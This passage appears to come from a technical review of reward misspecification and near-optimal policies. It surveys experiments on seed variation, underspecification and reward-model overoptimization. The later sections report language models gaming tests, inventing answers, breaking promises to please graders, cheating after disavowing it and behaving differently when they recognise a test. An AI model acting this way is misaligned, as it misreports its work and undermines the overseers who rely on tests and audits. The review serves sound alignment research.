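Broad training may override a favourable prior. *Physics of RL* (2026) models a system that can approach each task by reasoning about how it will be graded or by using skills specific to the task. On a single task, training can favour reasoning about the grader if it works better at first or improves faster with practice. Training on more kinds of task favours this reasoning if it works better on average and what the system learns about it transfers to other tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. In the simulations, adding enough kinds of task could overcome a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

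This hypothesis still needs testing on real models. If it holds, more varied training would rule out narrow mistakes such as collecting gold cupcakes, but it would also favour any motivation that earns reward everywhere, including seeking reward itself.

The main criticism of the behavioral selection model is that it leaves out reflection. A capable system might reflect on its aims and revise them, and the new aims could have little to do with what training rewarded. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that this was the most important omission and that reflection might even be the dominant influence on AI motivations. He compared reflection to cultural evolution, which explains much of what people want today. He still considers the model useful in the short to medium term. For a designer, the criticism means that a policy can look acceptable in its first hours of use and become unacceptable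 later, once the system has had time to reconsider its goals.

### Values that nobody maximizes

Turner questions whether learned values have to withstand being maximized. A system that searches for the plan with the highest evaluation will tend to find plans that the evaluation overrates, so the evaluation has to be right about every plan the system can think of. Turner considers this an unreasonable demand. He argues that values work differently in people, and could in AI systems too.

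On his account, a value is an influence on decisions that reinforcement has built up in particular situations. Someone who values candy might reach for it when hungry, plan trips to buy it and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value candy. The value does not have to take one exact form, and no part of the person searches for the plan that would activate it most strongly.

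Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Another child cares about working hard, and has no reason to exploit their own idea of hard work even if it is imprecise. Turner also expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid plans likely to corrupt its judgment. An agent that values diamonds, for example, would not set out to trick itself into overcounting them, because that would produce fewer diamonds.

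Critics have replied that a grader could also tolerate errors. If it compared each plan with a billion graded examples, losing a few would hardly matter. Others think Turner's argument applies to weaker forms of optimization than they expect from very capable AI systems.

If Turner is right, an agent can behave acceptably even though some near-optimal policies are unacceptable. The inclusion would still be sufficient to make a near-optimal agent acceptable, but it would no longer be necessary. However, training still selects behaviour by its reward, whatever goes on inside the agent. Suppose the hospital robot has come to value sterility, and its reward mistakenly scores the shortcut higher than the main corridor, though the robot has no wish to exploit the mistake. If it sometimes tries the shortcut in training and slack is low, each trip will strengthen whatever led it there, and its concern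 for sterility may not last.

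## Experiments on slack and on differences between near-optimal models

Carlsmith's arguments about slack are mostly theoretical, but researchers have tested related questions. Some repeat the same training many times and compare models with nearly equal scores. Others keep the reward fixed and optimize it harder to see whether behaviour gets worse.

### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

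On new sentences of the same kind, every run was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs of sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the nurse called the porter" does not imply "the porter called the nurse". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

The ordinary test could fail to reveal this difference because it contains few such pairs. If they made up 1.8% of the test, a rise from 0% to 66% on them would change the overall score by only 1.2 points, the full gap between the best and worst runs. The collapsed patient barely affected the hospital robot's average return for the same reason.

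McCoy and colleagues think many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a model learns. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that models that rely on word matching and models that rely on grammar lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Further training may therefore not turn one kind into the other.

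### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) name this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behaviour scores best on the data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so the most accurate model for a set of such photographs has to use the ink.

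In reward design, the ink example corresponds to an objective whose best policy is unacceptable. When the training process is underspecified, the best policy may be acceptable, but training can return an unacceptable one that scores nearly as well.

To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then stress-tested the models on behaviour that the ordinary test did not cover. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. Their results also suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce the ordinary score, since some models with equally good scores already behave that way.

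Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation doesn't rule it out. All 100 BERT runs got at most 4% of one group of passive sentences right. That mistake might have improved performance on the training data, or BERT might have been biased towards it over alternatives that performed equally well.

### Differences between newer language models

In most of these experiments, nobody knows how far the models are from the best possible score. An exception is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which compares 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. All 79 are perfectly accurate on data like their training data. Two rules fit that data. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Given "the nurse who has left was tired", the first rule produces "has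 the nurse who left was tired?" and the second produces "was the nurse who has left tired?"

On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, the models split into two clusters, one for each rule. The models had no shortfall in accuracy on the original data, so a smaller tolerance could not have excluded the wrong rule. Averaging over the 79 models would also be misleading, because the result would look like a half-correct model when most models followed one rule or the other.

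Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar clusters in larger models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture of training data. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to answer in the right format and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format in every run.

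These runs had very different scores, so they don't show how differently runs with equal scores can behave. But they show that a few training runs can all land in one cluster and make training look more consistent than it is. For instance, if 10% of runs behave badly, a set of five runs will include no bad ones 59% of the time.

Larger models may vary somewhat less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word. Late in training, the larger models came to agree more, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words, so an average over ordinary text could still miss disagreement in unusual situations. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, also reports that pretraining was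 mostly stable, with some exceptions.

Models that behave alike can work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a small model learned to interpret ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the parts that mattered most were in different layers. So an auditor who understands one copy can't assume that the same explanation applies to another.

Results for fine-tuning are mixed. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests for this effect in a range of open models, with two seeds each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three others with only one. Some of that inconsistency may come from the cut-off for significance. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, narrowly missed the cut-off with one seed (p = 0.051)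 and easily passed it with the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning task to look for a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. This is some evidence that the acceptable alternatives are rare or hard to reach, although other changes to training might produce them.

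*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model. All three runs always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length, but their accuracy varied. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or recipe. The standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, but with only three runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

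### Repeating reinforcement learning

Fewer studies repeat reinforcement learning on large models, and those that do usually report only scores. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to develop machine-learning software. Three runs with different seeds solved 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tasks like those in training, and 42% to 44% of less familiar ones. The agents may have solved different tasks or taken different risks, but success rates don't measure either difference.

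All three runs also started from the same fine-tuned model, which may have made them more alike. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives evidence that the starting model matters. It trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, 16 times each on the same sample answers with the same random rewards. The accuracy of the two versions changed differently.

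If rewards are random, every policy has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. Since the reward could not have favoured either outcome, the difference must come from the starting model. This is an extreme case of what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors.

### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when an agent gets better at earning a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and measured a true reward separately.

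As the agents' neural networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left their passengers stuck.

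Testing only the small networks would have given little warning of these sudden falls. In most tasks the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when hacking occurred, so a high correlation would not have reliably indicated safety.

Two further checks by Pan and colleagues come closer to comparing near-optimal policies, because the agents in each had similar proxy rewards but different true rewards. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about level while the true reward fell. Giving the pandemic agent more test results had a similar but weaker effect.

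Pan and colleagues chose flawed proxies on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. A larger network changes an agent's abilities rather than the slack in its training. Longer training is closer to a change in slack. In the Atari game, longer training raised the proxy reward throughout, but the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

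### Optimizing a reward model too hard

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this decline in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model for each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

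One method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This is the rough quantilizer described earlier, with the original language model as the trusted distribution. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold score, measured from where it started, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

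where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a similar curve that declines more slowly:

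$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The horizontal axis of these curves is the distance from the starting model, which doesn't show how far the model is from the best possible proxy score. This distance is also an inconsistent measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, and a model can move a long way without gaining any reward.

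Later work has partly confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the rise-and-fall shape is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A designer therefore can't use their results to calculate how many more ratings would make a given amount of optimization safe.

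### Stopping before the decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall using the polytope of occupancy measures. Training on the proxy moves the policy through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly the same direction, both returns rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction may still raise the proxy return while lowering the true one.

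For example, suppose a proxy scores the hospital robot's shortcut 11, the main corridor 10, the back corridor 9 and staying put 0. Their true values are 5, 10, 9 and 0. The robot starts by choosing among the four at random, and training changes its policy in whatever direction raises the proxy score fastest.

| Stage of training | Trips by the shortcut | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
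| Random start | 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Robot no longer stays put | 37% | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Robot no longer uses the back corridor | 67% | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Fully optimized | 100% | 11.0 | 5.0 |

At first, the robot mostly learns to start moving, which increases its return under both rewards. After that, it can increase the proxy return only by taking the shortcut on more trips.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, ignoring any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. If a step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward. The step can't lower the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently, as long as cos φ ≥ sin θ. The proxy return gained per unit of distance is ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward. So training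 should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu^{\pi_{i+1}} - \mu^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \lVert R \rVert \sin\theta.$$

The angle in the robot's example is 36°, and the rule stops training at the second row, where the true return is highest. But the robot then takes the shortcut on 37% of trips, which the hospital would not accept. The rule prevents a decline in the true return but does not ensure that the resulting policy is acceptable.

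In simulations with randomly generated rewards, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

These environments had at most a few hundred states, so the researchers could compute returns exactly. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the designer assumed an angle of 5° instead of 36°, training would continue to the third row, where the robot takes the shortcut on 67% of trips.

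### Reward hacking as reinforcement learning scales up

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning on language models than they did when Gao and colleagues ran their experiments. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after such training. They used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model could game the check by inventing an answer instead of honestly reporting the problem.

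The later model in each pair gamed the task 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability explains part of this, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting a model reason more had only a weak effect.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) followed a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, from before it had any safety training. To distinguish trying to please the grader from the motivation the developers intended, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

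| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This experiment combines the two approaches by varying the amount of training and separating motives that could earn equal reward. But it covers only one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognized such tests and adjusted their answers.

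More reinforcement learning increases reward hacking faster in some models than in others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B exploited the tests in a separate set of coding problems 3% of the time before reinforcement learning and 17% afterwards. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. As in Geodesic's simulations, a model that rarely tries a hack gets little reward for it.

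The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews three sets of results. More capable models usually cheated more in two of them, each with exceptions among one developer's models, and cheated less in the third. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less and a better reward reduced hacking further, but the best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

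In June 2026, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer.

The models can often predict that users would object to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed cheating when asked about it, but cheated anyway. In one test, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and in 70% when told not to reward hack.

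Testing before release doesn't reliably catch such behaviour. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It also found that one related problem, biased reasoning, had become less common in newer models, and suspects this is due to better training environments.

### Slack, flaws in the reward and the unknown tolerance

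More training gradually stops the robot from taking the shortcut if the shortcut scores 9.9 and the main corridor scores 10, but makes the shortcut its usual route if a flaw in the reward raises the shortcut's score to 10.1. With enough slack, either reward could produce either route, and the BERT experiment suggests that the random seed might determine which. A designer who sees the robot take the main corridor in a few runs can't tell which reward it was trained on.

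In both cases, the shortcut's return is within 0.1 of the best, so the near-optimal set includes it at any tolerance of at least 0.1. Changing the slack can make the shortcut more or less likely, but the hospital still has to change the reward or the environment to exclude it.

To apply the earlier guarantees to a trained model, a designer also needs to know its shortfall, which these experiments rarely measure. Their scores do set limits on it. The worst BERT run was at least 1.2 points below the best achievable accuracy, because another run scored that much higher, and at most 16.4 points below it, because no model can score above 100%. For the three agents in *MLToolBench*, the same reasoning puts the worst run's shortfall between 2 and 53 points.

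The upper limit is the safe choice for ε. But if the tolerance is 53 points out of 100, an agent can fail at more than half of its tasks, or behave unacceptably on half of them and succeed at the rest, and still count as near-optimal.
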